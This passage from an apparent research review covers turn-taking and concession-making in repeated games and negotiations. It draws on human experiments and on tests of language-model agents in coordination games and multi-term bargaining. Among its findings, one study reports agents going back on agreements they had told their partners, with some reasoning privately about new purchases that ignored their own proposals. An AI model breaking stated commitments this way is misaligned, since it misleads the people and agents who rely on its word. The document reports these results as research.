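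When players can switch at any moment, nothing marks the end of a turn. Zhao (2021), in *Taking Turns in Continuous Time*, found that a regular signal with no effect on payoffs made coordination and alternation much easier in a continuous-time Battle of the Sexes. The player who was getting less initiated most of the switches from one player's preferred outcome to the other's. In Lau and Mui's model, by contrast, each turn lasts one round, so the player who has just had the better outcome knows when to give it up and is supposed to do so unprompted.

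### What players can say

Talking helps more than any of this. Bjedov, Madiès and Villeval (2015), in *Communication and Coordination in a Two-Stage Game*, had pairs in Lyon play 20 rounds of a game in which successful coordination gave 12 to one player and 8 to the other. They counted a pair as taking turns if it kept this up for at least ten rounds:

| Communication before each round | Pairs that took turns |
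|---|---|
| None | 5 of 28 (18%) |
| Only one player can send messages | 24 of 31 (77%) |
| Both can chat | 20 of 22 (91%) |

The messages were not binding, but they let the players agree on an order and skip the opening contest. A player with sole control of the messages could have claimed more good turns, but only three senders kept the good turn for themselves throughout.

Of the 20 successful pairs in which both players could chat, 18 changed places every round, and two changed only once, after ten rounds. Lau and Mui's argument for short turns does not explain this, because these pairs had no opening contest. Pairs may have chosen short turns partly because they limit how much a cheat can take. One sender promised to hand over the good turn after ten rounds but did not. In the two pairs with one-way chat that did exchange ten-round turns, the sender took the bad turn first, so the partner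 had no reason to distrust the sender.

### When everyone knows the last round

If yielding always lowers a player's payoff in the current round and everyone knows which round is the last, backward induction implies that players will never take turns. Sibly, Tisdell and Evans (2015), in *Turn-Taking in Finitely Repeated Symmetric Games*, tested this with pairs of students who knew they would play exactly 30 rounds. In two of their three games, a player always earned more in the current round by insisting. A player who yielded to a partner who insisted earned 10 points instead of 11 in the low-conflict version, and 1 instead of 11 in the high-conflict version.

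| Game | Communication | Pairs that took turns, out of 16 | Still taking turns in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low conflict | None | 11 | 4 |
| Low conflict | Chat | 16 | 13 |
| High conflict | None | 9 | 5 |
| High conflict | Chat | 16 | 10 |

The predicted value is zero in every cell of the last two columns. The third game resembles the Battle of the Sexes, and turn-taking can be an equilibrium in it even when players know when the game will end. Without chat, 10 of 16 pairs took turns in this game, about the same as in the other two games.

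Sibly and colleagues explain this by supposing three kinds of player. Cooperative players enjoy keeping the arrangement and yield even in the last round. Competitive players hate to earn less than their partner and never yield. Self-seeking players care only about their own money, so they take turns as long as they think their partner may be cooperative, then defect at the end. A modest number of cooperative players can therefore sustain turn-taking among many others.

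Another possible explanation is that students had not yet worked out the backward induction. In a further experiment, students played the high-conflict game with five partners in succession, for 14 rounds each. Without chat, the number of pairs taking turns went from 9 of 16 with the first partner to 10 with the last, so turn-taking did not break down with experience. Defections at the end rose from two pairs to six. The students seem to have learned to cheat in the last round, but not to anticipate their partner's cheating and stop taking turns before then.

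The degree of conflict made little difference here, whereas it halved the rate of turn-taking in Hong Kong. With only 16 pairs per game, this experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

### Equal turns or equal money?

When one player gains more from a good turn than the other, players who both want to be fair may still disagree about what is fair. Romero and Zhang (2018), in *Normative conflict and history dependence in repeated coordination games*, studied this with 144 students at the University of Arizona. In one game, one player gets 20 when they choose her preferred outcome, and the other gets 10 when they choose his. The player who yields gets 0, and both lose 1 if they fail to coordinate. Equal turns give her an average of 10 and him 5. If she has one good turn for every two of his, both average 6.67. Always choosing her outcome produces the most money in total but gives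 him nothing.

The good turn was worth between one and five times as much to one player as to the other. When the stakes were unequal, 23% of pairs settled on equal turns, 18% on equal money and 5% on the largest total. About half never reached a lasting pattern, although matches ran for at least 67 rounds. In one match with payoffs of 20 and 10, one player kept signalling equal turns and the other equal money. They ended up with 4.5 each, and both would have done better under either rule. Players tended to favour the rule that benefited them. Romero and Zhang describe the same bias in an older bargaining experiment by John Kagel and colleagues, where two players divided 100 chips worth 10 cents each to one of them and 30 cents each to the other. Players appealed to equal chips or equal money, whichever gave them more.

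The pairs who chose equal money also complicate the prediction by Kuzmics and colleagues that people prefer simple patterns. With stakes of five to one, equal money requires a cycle of six rounds. Some pairs followed such a cycle, and one pair followed a cycle of 17 rounds. When the stakes are equal, plain alternation is both the simplest rule and the fairest, so experiments with equal stakes cannot show whether people alternate because it is simple or because it is fair.

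Romero and Zhang also varied the players' experience. Some groups started with equal stakes and moved to increasingly unequal ones, while others did the reverse. Both kinds of group played their third match with stakes of three to one. Of the pairs who had started with very unequal stakes, 25% settled on equal money and 19% on equal turns. Of those who had started with equal stakes, 14% settled on equal money and 33% on equal turns. These differences are borderline statistically significant, but the players' own willingness to cooperate cannot explain them, because the researchers chose the order of the stakes.

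People can also avoid the dispute by settling for something worse. In *Compromise or Alternation?* (2026), an experiment at Shandong University, pairs could alternate between two unequal splits of 300 or choose a third outcome that gave each player 100, less than the average of 150 each would get by alternating. Alternation was the most common strategy at every level of inequality, but more pairs accepted the compromise when the split was 250 and 50 than when it was 180 and 120. The average from alternating was the same in both cases, but players stood to lose more under the 250 and 50 split if their partner failed to return the favour.

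### Couples who settle several disputes

*Taking it in turn* (Munro, McNally and Popov, 2008) looked for reciprocal concessions among 82 established couples, who have more reason to care about each other than strangers in a laboratory do. The study recruited them at a garden party and a heritage day near London. Each partner first chose separately between pairs of prizes, such as household goods and theatre trips. Across all couples, partners disagreed on 380 questions. Each couple then made the same choices together and received one prize, from a randomly selected question.

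In 54 of the 76 couples with enough disputes to analyse, a partner who had just lost a dispute was less likely to lose the next one than you would expect from their overall record. The couples could see all the questions at once, so they could have chosen the best combination of prizes regardless of order. Munro and colleagues therefore think the partners were also looking after their relationship by showing that they took each other's wishes seriously.

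The test slightly exaggerates the effect. It assumes that chance would produce such a result in half of all couples, but if a partner loses two of five disputes in random order, the losses will be non-consecutive 60% of the time. A separate analysis also found that losing one dispute raised the chance of winning the next, though only among married couples, and the sample had just 20 unmarried couples. Even so, the partners were far from alternating strictly. The winner changed from one dispute to the next less than half the time, and in 13 couples the same partner won every dispute.

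### Haggling over a price

Buyers and sellers of a single item cannot promise each other a better deal next time, but they often return concessions within the same negotiation. The largest study of this is *Sequential Bargaining in the Field* (2020), by Matthew Backus, Thomas Blake, Bradley Larsen and Steven Tadelis. It uses records from more than 25 million eBay listings where the seller named a price but also invited offers. A buyer could propose a lower price, and the seller could accept it, refuse it or make a counteroffer.

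About a third of these negotiations ended in immediate agreement, as in Rubinstein's model. Most of the others ended in a delayed agreement or none, which fits models where neither side knows what the other would accept. Stronger bargaining power and better alternatives also improved a party's result, as theory predicts.

People conceded gradually between their first and last offers, and larger concessions by one side tended to go with larger concessions by the other. This pattern is harder to explain. Neither side concedes this way in Abreu and Gul's war of attrition, and only the seller makes offers in the bicycle example. The eBay pattern looks more like the imitation tactics that Faratin and colleagues programmed into their agents, but it does not prove that one concession causes the next. If an item is plainly overpriced, the seller may be ready to come down a long way for that reason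 alone, while a buyer who badly wants it may be ready to go up.

People on eBay also favoured offers halfway between the two most recent ones, both when making offers and when deciding whether to accept. Daniel Keniston, Bradley Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness in Incomplete Information Bargaining*, found the same preference in seven settings, including used cars, housing, injury claims, rickshaw rides and international tariffs. They show that splitting the difference can be an equilibrium when both sides have private information, but it is one of many, so the theory allows the habit without predicting it, much as the folk theorem allows turn-taking.

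The halfway point need not be fair, because it depends on the offers already made. If a seller asks $200 and a buyer offers $100, they would meet at $150, but if the buyer had opened at $80, they would meet at $140. Splitting the difference also gives both sides a reason to concede slowly. If the buyer is offering $100, a seller who drops from $200 to $160 moves the halfway point from $150 to $130, giving up $20 before the buyer has conceded anything. Compte and Jehiel's explanation of small steps may therefore apply even without an arbitrator, if both sides expect to split the difference.

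Negotiators also draw inferences from the sizes of successive concessions. Kian Siong Tey and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Concession Patterns on Negotiations*, studied concessions that shrink each time, as when a seller comes down by $20, then $10, then $5. People who received such offers inferred that the other side was close to its limit. They made less ambitious counteroffers and ended up with worse deals.

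This supports the idea that negotiators learn about each other from offers, but it fits poorly with models in which everyone draws the right conclusion. A seller who could go much lower can make smaller and smaller concessions just as easily as one who has almost reached the limit, so a rational buyer would give the pattern little weight unless sellers lost something by bluffing.

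## Do language models take turns in repeated games?

Researchers can have a language model play a repeated game by describing the payoffs in a prompt, asking for a choice, adding the result to the prompt and asking again. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) used this method to test five models available in 2023 on the 10/7 game: GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 70B and two older OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. Developers have long since replaced all five, but the results still shape how people describe language models. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) relies on them for its account of this game.

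### GPT-4 and an alternating partner

In the main test, GPT-4 played ten rounds with a scripted partner that alternated between the two options. The partner started with GPT-4's favourite, so GPT-4 only had to give way in the even-numbered rounds. Instead, it chose its own favourite all ten times. The two coordinated in half the rounds, which gave GPT-4 an average of 5 points per round. It would have averaged 8.5 by alternating with the partner.

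GPT-4 gained nothing from this stubbornness. Whenever the partner insisted, GPT-4 got 0 by insisting too and could have had 7 by yielding. A player might accept that loss for a while to get the partner to give in for good, and so earn 10 instead of 7 on each later bad turn. But only two more bad turns remain after the sixth round, so even if the partner was certain to give in, GPT-4 would gain only 6 points, less than the 7 it gave up in that round.

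Akata and colleagues reordered and relabelled the options, expressed the payoffs in dollars or coins, and described the game as a cooking competition or a joint project, but GPT-4 never alternated. When they gradually changed the payoffs until the other option became its preferred option, GPT-4 switched to choosing that one every time.

However, GPT-4 could recognise the pattern. It correctly predicted its partner's next move from the fifth round on when asked during the game, and from the third round on when it observed the same game from outside.

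### Predicting before choosing

The researchers then had GPT-4 predict its partner's move each round and use that prediction to choose its own, a method they call social chain-of-thought prompting. As player 1, GPT-4 now began to alternate in the fifth round and coordinated with the scripted partner in 80% of rounds. As player 2, it coordinated with the alternating partner in only 30% of rounds, compared with 50% without the prediction step.

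The prediction step also helped when GPT-4 played with people. Akata and colleagues had 195 people play ten rounds each of the Battle of the Sexes and the Prisoner's Dilemma with GPT-4, with or without the prediction step. In the Battle of the Sexes, people whose partner predicted first coordinated more often and earned more. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation rose slightly, but people's scores hardly changed. Participants were also more likely to think the predicting version was human. People didn't play each other, so the experiment can't show how close GPT-4 came to human rates of turn-taking.

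In all the games between models, each model had to answer with a single letter, without first reasoning in writing. Many later models reason first by default, which can make a large difference even in easy games. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) used a repeated game with no conflict of interest, where cooperating is a player's best choice whatever the other does. Models that answered without a reasoning stage, including Claude 3.5, often failed to cooperate, while reasoning models, including Claude 4.6, cooperated in every round of the main experiment. GPT-4's stubbornness is therefore weak evidence about newer models, although a game without conflict doesn't test whether they would accept the worse outcome when it is their turn to do so.

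### Coordination without turn-taking

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models in 38 games, including two versions of the Battle of the Sexes. The newest were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Across six coordination games, the models' coordination rates ranged from 62% to 85%.

A high coordination rate doesn't show that players took turns, because they also coordinate in every round if one always insists and the other always yields. Combined earnings don't show it either. *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025) reports the combined rewards of pairs of models in a repeated Battle of the Sexes. In ten rounds of the 10/7 game, the combined reward would be 170 whether the players alternated or one of them always yielded. The study does show that results can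 vary widely with the model and the language of the prompt, and that pairs prompted with selfish personalities earned less.

Affonso's results on cooperation suggest that findings about one model may not hold for the next. In games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50% of the time and the later GPT-5 Nano only 1.5%. Among Google's models, cooperation rose from 8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% for Gemini 3 Flash.

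The models also behaved differently when they knew a round was the last. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in most rounds up to the ninth but never in the tenth. This difference would matter for turn-taking in the fishing games, but not in the Battle of the Sexes, where yielding benefits a player even in the last round.

Claude Opus 4.6 usually copied its partner's last move, cooperating 93% of the time after the partner had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after the partner had defected. Players who follow Lau and Mui's strategy also alternate by copying their partner's last move. This result doesn't show whether Claude Opus 4.6 would do the same in the Battle of the Sexes. The evidence on the strongest models is also thin, because Affonso ran each of them only once per game and opponent, and only against fixed strategies.

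### Four rounds with free conversation

In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) measured alternation directly, using a richer game in which the players could talk. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash, pairing each model with itself and with the other two.

Two agents buy resources such as wood, stone and gold from a shared pool and use them for projects that earn points. Each agent has three projects, which the other can't see. Before buying, each can send the other up to five messages. They then buy at the same time, and if together they ask for more of any resource than the pool contains, neither earns anything that round. The game lasts four rounds, with a fresh pool each time.

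The researchers measured conflict by dividing the most the two agents could earn together by the sum of what each could earn with the pool to itself. A ratio of 1 means both can have everything they want. At a ratio of about 0.5, the most they can earn together is roughly what one could earn alone.

In one high-conflict scenario, each agent's best project needs three units of stone and earns 9 points, but the pool has only ten units. One agent can run its project three times for 27 points, which leaves the other with minor projects worth 2. If they divide the stone equally, they earn 9 and 13. If they take turns using nine units, each averages 14.5 points per round, more than either earns from an equal split.

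Conversation made a large difference. The following table gives averages for pairs of identical models. Efficiency is the joint reward as a share of the best possible one, and a valid round is one in which the agents did not ask for more than the pool contained:

| Conflict | Efficiency without talk | Efficiency with talk | Valid rounds without talk | Valid rounds with talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
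| High (0.5) | 18.0% | 63.2% | 21.8% | 69.5% |
| Moderate (0.8) | 29.0% | 75.3% | 33.0% | 81.2% |
| None (1.0) | 56.8% | 87.2% | 61.5% | 91.2% |

But the agents seldom used the conversation to take turns. In games where the projects stayed the same, the agent with the higher reward changed from one round to the next only 16.3% of the time, and changed after every round in only 2.2% of games. If a coin toss had decided each round, these figures would have been 50% and 12.5%.

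### Did alternation get a fair chance?

These percentages come from 360 of the 720 games, and in many of those 360 the agents had no reason to alternate. A third had no conflict, so both agents could earn their maximum in every round. In half, one agent lost its memory after each round and the prompt told the agents that they would face a different opponent every time, so neither could expect a concession to be repaid. Only 120 of the 360 games had both a conflict and a lasting partner.

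The overall rate of 2.2% corresponds to about eight games. Even if all eight were among the 120 games where alternation made sense, the agents would have sustained it in less than 7% of them. The 16.3% figure is harder to interpret. If all the changes took place in those 120 games, the advantage would have switched between the agents about half the time, as often as if a coin toss had decided it. Some of these changes may not reflect concessions, because the measure treats a tie as if the second agent had come out ahead, so a failed round in which both earn nothing can look like a change of turns.

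Four rounds would be far too few for agents to discover alternation by accident, as Helbing and colleagues' drivers did. But agents who can talk could agree on an order before the first purchase, as most of the human pairs with chat did in Lyon, and each would then get two good turns in the four rounds. The measure requires a perfect record, so a pair that agreed only after a bad first round might not count.

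The benefits of alternation may also have been harder to see in these scenarios than in the Battle of the Sexes, where both players can read them off four pairs of numbers. Here, the models had to learn about each other's projects, work out which resource was scarce and compare a schedule of turns with the best division within a single round. Yao and colleagues kept only scenarios in which every model could find the best joint purchase for one round when it saw both sets of projects. This filter rules out some arithmetic failures, but doesn't show that the models could work out the benefits of a four-round plan.

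To test whether private information was the main obstacle, the researchers showed GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash each other's projects from the start. The pair's efficiency rose from 80% to 85%, but the share of rounds with the best joint result did not improve. The agents also became more likely to repeat a safe allocation that was not the best available. Across all pairings, agents with unchanged projects repeated their exact joint purchase in 46.5% of rounds. An agent that got the better share in the first round could easily keep it for the rest of the game.

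Agents also often broke their agreements. In 42% of the cases where the two agents together asked for more than the pool contained, an agent had gone back on something it told its partner, according to a language model that Yao and colleagues used as a judge. Some agents proposed a division and then worked out a new purchase without mentioning the proposal in their private reasoning. Turn-taking requires an agent to keep an agreement for longer, because it must do in the second round what it promised in the first.

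The study is good evidence that these three models seldom establish lasting alternation on their own within four rounds. No human pairs played the game, so the study doesn't show how the models compare with people. It also didn't test prompts that suggest taking turns.

### Two copies of one model

Companies often run many copies of the same model as separate agents. These copies can easily predict each other's reasoning, but this can make it harder for them to coordinate when they need to act differently.

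In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had pairs of copies of the same model play a game once, without communication, after telling each copy that its partner was the same model. They tested 13 models: Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and 11 smaller open models with up to 14 billion parameters. On their scale, 1 is the best joint result, 0 is what players get in the worst equilibrium that treats them alike, and −1 is the worst possible result.

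Most models did well when both players needed to make the same choice. When the players needed to make different choices, several open models scored below −0.5. Scores in the Battle of the Sexes varied widely. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.47 and 0.60, while the open model Gemma 4 e4B scored −0.88. In the 10/7 game, players in the random equilibrium coordinate 48% of the time. With these scores, GPT-5.6 Luna would coordinate about 73% to 79% of the time and Gemma 4 e4B about 6%.

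To see why, suppose each copy insists with the same probability q and they choose independently. They then take different roles with probability 2q(1 − q), which is never more than one half. If they only have to choose the same option, they can succeed every time by always picking a particular one.

The Battle of the Sexes allows both kinds of reasoning. Two copies will earn nothing if each reasons "I'll take the option I prefer", but they will coordinate if each reasons "we should both take the first option on the list", although one of them gets the worse outcome. A pair that succeeds more than half the time must be using something other than a shared tendency to insist or yield, perhaps the order of the options or the players' numbers. Sinishaw and colleagues describe the copies as players 1 and 2, but they also attribute the failures to the lack of a player number, so it is unclear whether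 the copies could have used player numbers.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in theory, using a model of players who know they are likely to act alike. In the Stag Hunt, where both players gain most if both take a risk, the only solution in which sufficiently similar players behave alike is for both to take it. In Chicken, where one driver has to swerve and each wants the other to do it, similar players end up choosing at random.

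Repetition can solve this problem, because the opening contest eventually gives the copies different histories. But the contest can be long: it lasts between five and six rounds on average if each copy insists 90% of the time, and about 50 if each insists 99% of the time. Two copies that always give the same answer to the same prompt may never choose differently.

Models don't always randomise when they should. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) examined how four models reasoned in a game where the best strategy is partly random. In a sample of 20 replies, Claude Haiku 5.5 worked out the correct odds every time, but then chose an option for a specific reason, such as its higher probability or the players' joint earnings. Gemma 4 31B mentioned a coin, a die or a flip in only 21% of its replies. In one of the two roles, both models' choices were still close to the correct odds overall, because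 their reasons varied between replies. This variation could lead two copies of a model to choose differently, but nobody has designed it to do so.

### When prediction backfires

Predicting its partner's moves helped GPT-4 against a partner that followed a fixed pattern, but it helps less when two copies of a model play each other. If each copy predicts that the other will insist, both yield and fail to coordinate. If each then predicts that the other will yield again, both insist and fail again.

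In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) measured turn-taking between pairs of copies of Qwen3.5-35B. The copies had ten steps to collect eight targets and could not communicate. At each step, they had to choose different targets in one version of the game and the same target in the other. One copy was labeled "Leader" and the other "Follower".

| Method | Success when copies must differ | Success when copies must match |
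|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 41% | 97% |
| Predict the partner first | 73% | 87% |
| Work out each role's share from the shared situation | 99% | 100% |

Predicting each other's choices helped the copies choose differently, because even a wrong guess could lead one of them to a different choice. But it also led copies to choose differently when they needed to match. Their predictions were right more than 90% of the time when they had to match, although they hardly needed predictions then, and only about 30% of the time when they had to differ.

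The third method is Yuan and colleagues' own. Each copy works out a division of the task that any copy would arrive at, then takes the part that belongs to its label. When the copies had to differ and the models' answers had no randomness, copies with labels but without these instructions never finished the task. An equivalent rule for the Battle of the Sexes would give the Leader its preferred outcome in odd rounds and the Follower its preferred outcome in even ones. The experiment didn't test such a schedule, and because the copies shared a goal, neither had to accept a worse outcome.

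Asking agents to think about their partner can also fail when the two are different models. Yao and colleagues tried this with Qwen 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in high-conflict games, and the share of rounds with the best joint result fell from 21% to 16%. Telling the agents to disclose their projects instead raised the share to 29%. With only 20 games, the drop amounts to three or four rounds and could be chance, but it does not support prediction as a general remedy.

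Pairing different models may improve efficiency. With high conflict, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini reached 80% efficiency as a pair, compared with 64% and 68% when each played with a copy of itself. Their differences may have made it easier to take separate roles. But the mixed pair also did better than either model with its copy when there was no conflict, so the two models may have complemented each other in other ways.

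### Sharing a single place over many rounds

In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) studied a repeated problem much closer to the fishing spot. Three or four agents decided in each round whether to use a resource with room for one or two of them. They could not communicate, and saw only how many agents had used the resource in recent rounds. Each game lasted 30 to 100 rounds, far more than in the other experiments. Agents based on larger models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds. Agents based on smaller models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku) did so in 53.8%, although the two sets of games also differed in other ways.

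If three agents share one place and each uses it at random a third of the time, they overload it in only 26% of rounds. If they took turns, they would never overload it. Mori and Johnson attribute the high overload rates to the agents' similar reasoning, which leads them to go or stay away at the same time.

However, the payoffs gave the agents little reason to rotate. An agent gained a point by staying away from an overloaded resource but lost a point by staying away when there was room. With three agents and one place, the group's total was −1 whether one agent used the resource or two overloaded it. An agent waiting for its turn would have lost a point each time. The high overload rates therefore don't show that these models would fail to rotate in a game that rewarded it.

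### The newest models

There seem to be no published tests of turn-taking in models released since mid-2026. The closest evidence concerns other strategic skills. *GENSTRAT* (2026), which generates new games to test strategic reasoning, includes results from September 2026 for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. GPT-6 Astra chose an optimal action 99% of the time.

A model this capable should easily find the best reply to an alternating partner, which is to yield whenever the partner insists. Skill at finding the best reply has less effect on the outcome when the partner has no fixed pattern, because the best reply depends on what the partner does. Two excellent players could still start by colliding, or settle into a pattern where the same one always yields.

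## How do language models make concessions when they negotiate a deal?

If a deal has several parts, two negotiators can trade one part for another within a single negotiation, much as players who take turns in a repeated game trade one round for another.

Suppose a buyer and a dealer have agreed on the price of a car but still disagree about two things. The buyer wants the car this week instead of next month, which is worth $600 to her and would cost the dealer $100. She also wants an extended warranty, which is worth $200 to her and would cost him $500. The following table shows what each gains compared with losing on both points:

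| Deal | Buyer gains | Dealer gains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meet halfway on both points | $400 | $300 | $700 |
| Fast delivery, no warranty | $600 | $500 | $1,100 |
| Slow delivery, with warranty | $200 | $100 | $300 |

Both sides do better with fast delivery and no warranty than by meeting halfway. Each gives up something that matters little to them but a lot to the other, and gets something that matters a lot to them in return. The swap between Bill and Jack in Nash's example works the same way. If the two sides were negotiating only the price, no such trade would be possible.

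To make this trade, the dealer has to find out what the buyer cares about and then ask for something in return. For example, if he learns that she needs the car quickly, he can offer fast delivery on condition that she drops the warranty. If he promises it without asking for anything, he has nothing left to trade when the warranty comes up.

### Knowing what the other side wants

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar et al., 2026) tested whether language models make such trades. Two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiated the sale of a car with ten open terms, including the price, delivery date, interior and warranty. Each agent's utility was a weighted sum over the terms, with new random weights in each negotiation. Some agents received a ranked list of the other side's priorities. The prompt advised them to use these priorities as leverage and never to give the other side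 what it wanted without getting something in return.

The researchers ran 100 negotiations in each condition and rescaled the utilities so that 0 is an agent's walk-away point and 1 is its ideal deal:

| Who had the other side's priorities | Buyer's utility | Seller's utility | Talks that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
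| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Sellers that knew the buyer's priorities did worse than sellers that didn't, and the buyers gained. DeepSeek-R1 showed the same pattern, although its sellers lost less. These comparisons cover only completed deals. If failed talks count as 0, informing only the Qwen seller lowers its average from 0.39 to 0.31 and leaves the buyer's almost unchanged. More talks failed when only the Qwen seller was informed, but this may be due to chance, and it did not happen with DeepSeek-R1.

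The agents had understood the lists. Both models reason in writing before each message, and the researchers used a language model to extract from this reasoning what each agent believed about the other. By the middle of the talks, over 70% of the priorities that informed buyers had named were among the seller's five most important and had the correct direction. One informed buyer noted before the first offer that the seller wanted a high price, a sedan and annual service.

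However, the sellers rarely got anything in return for their concessions. When the two sides wanted different options for the car model, interior, warranty or service plan, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases, depending on the term. Sellers that gave way on the model or interior did not get a better price. Their final prices were, on average, within $1,000 of those in deals where the buyer gave way.

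Cosentino and colleagues also checked what happened to an agent's own top priorities when it moved its offer toward the other side's wishes. On average, the offer became no better on those priorities, and often worse. An agent that opens by demanding everything can at best hold its main demands steady while it gives up minor ones, so no change isn't a sign of poor bargaining. Declines are stronger evidence of it, because those agents were giving ground on what they valued most. When only one side had a list, that side tended to make the worst concessions.

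The prompts may have contributed to this, because they told the agents that making a deal was important. Walking away was also worth only as much as the worst contract an agent could sign, so almost any deal was better than none. Sellers with a better fallback might have asked for more.

Sharing preferences helped pairs find better deals. When both sides had the lists, their combined utility rose from 1.096 to 1.148. In a second experiment, the average distance of completed deals from Pareto efficiency also fell, from 0.084 to 0.053. However, an agent could not count on gaining from information that only it had.

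### Opening prices and stated trades

In 123 sales of sedans, the final price closely followed the first price either agent proposed and depended only weakly on how much each agent cared about price. In an efficient deal, the price should depend strongly on these preferences, because two agents who each value a deal as a weighted sum of its terms do best when each term goes almost entirely to the side that cares more about it relative to the other terms. For example, a buyer who cares mainly about the model and interior should get both and pay a high price.

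Cosentino and colleagues did not set the opening prices at random, so opening and final prices may be related because both reflect a shared idea of what a sedan costs. But the same relationship would appear if the agents started from the first number and split the difference, as people on eBay often do.

The researchers then had both agents fill in a form before every offer, naming one term to concede, one to demand in return, and a package phrased as "I'll give them this if they give me that". Among Qwen agents that knew each other's priorities, the form raised the failure rate from 13% to 20% and left deals about as far from efficient as before. Deals moved slightly closer to the Nash bargaining solution with both models, but each change was small enough to be due to chance.

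Sensible trades can fail to combine into a deal. In one exchange, a buyer offered a 15% down payment in return for a $7,000 trade-in allowance. The seller offered to include the accessories, but only if the allowance went back to $5,000. Each offer paired a concession with a demand, but the seller's offer cancelled the buyer's proposed trade instead of building on it.

Newer models also have trouble using some kinds of information. In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, in price negotiations with a simulated partner. Because the researchers had written the partner's rules, they could estimate the best possible play and calculate the exact odds of each possible value of the partner's hidden limit. Giving Claude Opus 4.7 these odds closed only 1% of the gap between its results and the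 best play, while revealing the partner's actual limit, urgency and attitude closed all of it. GPT-4o-mini, a much weaker model, gained little from either.

Claude Opus 4.7 gained a lot from a plain fact, while informed sellers in the car experiment gained nothing. This may be because the car sellers were negotiating a price and Opus was negotiating a ten-term deal. An agent that knows the most a buyer will pay knows roughly what price to ask. If it knows the buyer's priorities, it still has to work out which terms to exchange.

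### Agreement, delay and lost surplus

Theory predicts delay and some failed deals when both sides have private information. Two 2026 studies measured how much of the surplus, the total gain available from a deal, language models lose this way.

In Liang and Xu (2026), *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, a buyer and a seller negotiate how many units of a product to trade and the total payment. The quantity determines how much there is to share, and the payment divides it. Only the buyer knows whether demand will be high or low, and a buyer with high demand has a reason to pretend that it is low. Liang and Xu calculated how perfectly rational players would handle this. They then had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba play 2,160 negotiations against copies of themselves:

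| | Language models | Rational players |
|---|---|---|
| Talks that ended in agreement | 98.9% | 100% |
| Average number of rounds | 2.98 | 1.25 |
| Surplus realised, ignoring delay | 95.4% | 100% |
| Surplus realised after discounting | 66.2% | 96.4% |

The loss from delay depends on the discount factors in the prompts, which ranged from 0.4 to 0.9 per round. Two language models can finish a round in seconds, so a real company would lose much less from delay unless a manager had to approve each offer. The most capable models took 3.25 rounds, compared with 2.75 for the weakest, but realised 98.9% of the undiscounted surplus, compared with 91.0%.

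The weakest models agreed to contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, despite instructions to reject them. The most capable models never agreed to one. Nearly all of these contracts came from GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, the only two models tested that do not reason before answering.

More patient agents got more of the surplus, as in Rubinstein's model, but the models stayed closer to an even split than rational players would. With a buyer discount factor of 0.4 and a seller discount factor of 0.9, rational play gives the buyer about 13% of the surplus, but the models' buyers got 40%. When the buyer was the more patient side, it got 71%, compared with 91% under rational play. Buyers' average share also varied by developer, from 40% with OpenAI's models to 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. Alibaba's high figure is partly due to weak selling, because its buyers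 were bargaining against copies of themselves. When Qwen3-Max sold to the other two companies' best models, it kept only 27% of the surplus.

In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) held a tournament of 15,000 price negotiations among five models released in 2025. Each model played both roles against every model, including itself, over the same 600 products. The seller posted a price first, and the two sides then had up to ten rounds to negotiate. For the 400 products where some price suited both sides, the models reached a deal about 94% of the time, usually after six or seven rounds. Only the price was negotiable, so any deal between the two sides' limits captured the whole surplus, and almost all the lost surplus came from failed talks.

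The models differed much more in how much they kept:

| Model | Share of surplus as buyer | Share as seller | Deals reached as buyer | Deals reached as seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47% | 77% | 98% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 73% | 97% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35% | 50% | 94% | 92% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34% | 58% | 94% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 58% | 86% | 95% |

As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its cost, while the others opened at about twice theirs, and it then conceded faster than any of them. If an item cost it $100, it would ask for about $304 and then about $192, roughly where the other sellers began. As a buyer, Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest and reached the fewest deals. Five models are too few to isolate the effect of concession speed, but conceding quickly did not guarantee a deal. The prompt advised every model to make ambitious opening offers, so the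 ranking partly reflects how well each one followed that advice.

For the other 200 products, no price suited both sides, which tested whether agents would walk away. They nearly always did, but two of the weaker sellers sometimes agreed to sell at a loss when the buyer was o3. GPT-4.1 did so in 11.5% of these cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5%.

### Letting a formula set the price

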